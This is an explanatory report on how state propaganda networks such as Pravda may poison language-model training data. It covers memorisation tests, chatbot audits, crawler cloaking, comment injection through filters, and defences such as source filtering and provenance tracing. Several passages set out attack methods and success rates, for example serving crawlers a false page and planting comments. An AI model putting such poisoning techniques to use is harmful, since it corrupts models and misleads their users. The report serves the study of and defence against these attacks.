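DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, had been trained on an article by giving it the opening sentence and checking whether it produced the rest. The model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab also tried older material.

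| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | Not testable |
| A January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
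| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Yes | Almost word for word |

A near-verbatim continuation is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, although the model may have got it from a copy on another site. Failure to continue the text is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because models can't recite most of their training text. DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data is fair for the RT article, but for Pravda the evidence shows only that its pages are in the archive.

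Most reports about the Pravda network and chatbots concern web search. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots in its audit repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) covered the audit under a headline about training data, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting even answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, mostly while questioning it. Almost all the citations were in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories and had no coverage in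 reputable outlets.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics with few reliable sources, rather than to successful grooming. But an attacker can exploit a data void by being the first to write about a topic, so the two explanations overlap. Their test used only 13 questions, and because the chatbots had web search, it can't show what the models learned in training.

The 40,000 archived pages are not directly comparable to the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, because those 250 all trained the same response to the same trigger, while Pravda's articles cover thousands of subjects. The network might have the most influence on a claim that many of its articles repeat and few other sites discuss.

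### Pages that look different to a crawler

Split-view poisoning depends on a page changing over time, but a server can also send two visitors different pages at the same moment. Crawlers usually identify themselves by name and often connect from known addresses, so an attacker's server could recognise a crawler and send it the false shipwreck story while showing people an accurate article. A hash of the crawler's copy would be correct, and a person who checked the live page would find nothing wrong.

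Crawlers sometimes save different content from what visitors see, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. DFRLab found this on the websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media. The article text appears only after a browser runs the page's JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do, so the archive contains empty pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that automatically placed ads were also missing from the raw HTML that Common Crawl stores, although a crawler that runs JavaScript does collect them. Such ads are therefore a poor way to poison a Common Crawl dataset.

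A maintainer could check whether sites deliberately serve the crawler different content by fetching a sample of pages with the usual crawler and, at the same moment, with an ordinary browser on an unrelated network. Many mismatches would be harmless, since websites personalise pages and put articles behind paywalls. Reviewers should also read the stored copy instead of the live page, because only the stored copy shows what a model would be trained on.

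### Agreement among websites

If hashes and timing can't exclude a planted page, the maintainer has to judge its content or its source. For example, the maintainer could accept a claim only if several independent websites make it. The attacker's shipwreck story would then need support from sites that the attacker doesn't run.

It is hard to establish that websites are independent. A program that counted domains would treat the Pravda network's 87 sites as 87 independent sources. Even sites with different owners copy from each other. ISD found hundreds of outside webpages that cite the network, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's articles among Wikipedia's sources.

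The rule would also discard a lot of good material. The sailing club, for example, may be the only source for the history of its lighthouse. In a data void there is nothing to compare a claim with, so the rule must either reject everything on the topic or make an exception that an attacker could use.

### Choosing sources and filtering pages

Developers can also exclude sources they distrust. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and to its developers' knowledge nobody had previously filtered state propaganda this way for language model training. A blocklist can contain only sites that someone has already exposed, and an attacker can move to new domains. A list of approved sources is stricter, but it leaves out most of the web, and an approved site may still let strangers post comments.

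*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment would get through. The study found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. It then replaced existing comments in stored copies with planted text, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3:

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

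The chance that a page accepts comments is 0.034, the chance that the planted text survives the conversion from HTML to plain text is 0.719, and the chance that the page then passes the filters is 0.055. To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section.

The filters removed almost 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages with their original comments, so they weren't detecting the poison. The filters reject pages for being short, repetitive or badly written, and an attacker who owns a site can avoid those faults.

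The study suggests removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added comments. Having a model rewrite the training text also helps against some attacks. In the study's tests, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter also has to be nearly perfect. If an attacker plants 10,000 and the filter catches 97%, 300 remain. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that poison written in ordinary prose gives a filter little to detect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that can survive data-level defences. Mixing in clean examples weakened the attack, but only a developer with enough trusted data can do that.

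### Tracing a bad source afterwards

Some planted pages will get through, so developers need a way to find them later. But developers have usually merged the text, shuffled it and cut it into tokens before it reaches a model, and may no longer know which website supplied a passage.

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a system that tracks where training records come from. When a program writes a record, the system stores the record's SHA-256 hash with links to its source and authors. If someone later withdraws an author's work, the system follows the links to list every affected record. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, discarding the whole dataset to remove an author's contributions deleted up to 101 times as much as necessary, compared with 1.3 times when using the links. The tracking slowed data processing by 1.3% to 19%, depending on the software.

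Xue designed the system for people who want their own work removed, but it could also find everything from a malicious website. It works only if the developer recorded the source when collecting the data. A crawler always has the address of a page, but the address doesn't show who wrote a comment there or whether two domains have the same owner.

Deleting the records cleans the dataset but does not change models already trained on it. Retraining without them is the reliable remedy but is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to weaken the influence of chosen data, is cheaper but less certain to work. Xue tested it on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and found that unlearning with the traced records damaged the model's other abilities less than unlearning with the same number of random records.

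Hashes and fixed copies help in such an investigation, even though they did not keep the pages out. Suppose researchers expose the network behind the shipwreck article in 2028. A developer who pinned the training data can search the manifest for the network's domains, read the stored pages exactly as the model received them, and identify every model trained on them. The developer could also train two small models, one with the pages and one without, to measure their effect. The live websites might not provide this evidence, because the attacker may have deleted or rewritten them by then.

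In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, describes the first step of such a search, in which he checked Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains linked to Pravda. Outsiders can search the archive because it is public, but it doesn't show which pages a particular developer kept. DFRLab had to infer that from Llama's output, and could not tell whether Meta had filtered out the Doppelgänger pages or the model had not memorised them.

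To answer that question, a developer would need a manifest of the data that remained after filtering, with a count of how often each item appeared in training. The developer would also have to keep the text itself, because an investigator with only a hash can confirm that a suspected page was in the dataset but can't discover what an unknown page contained.
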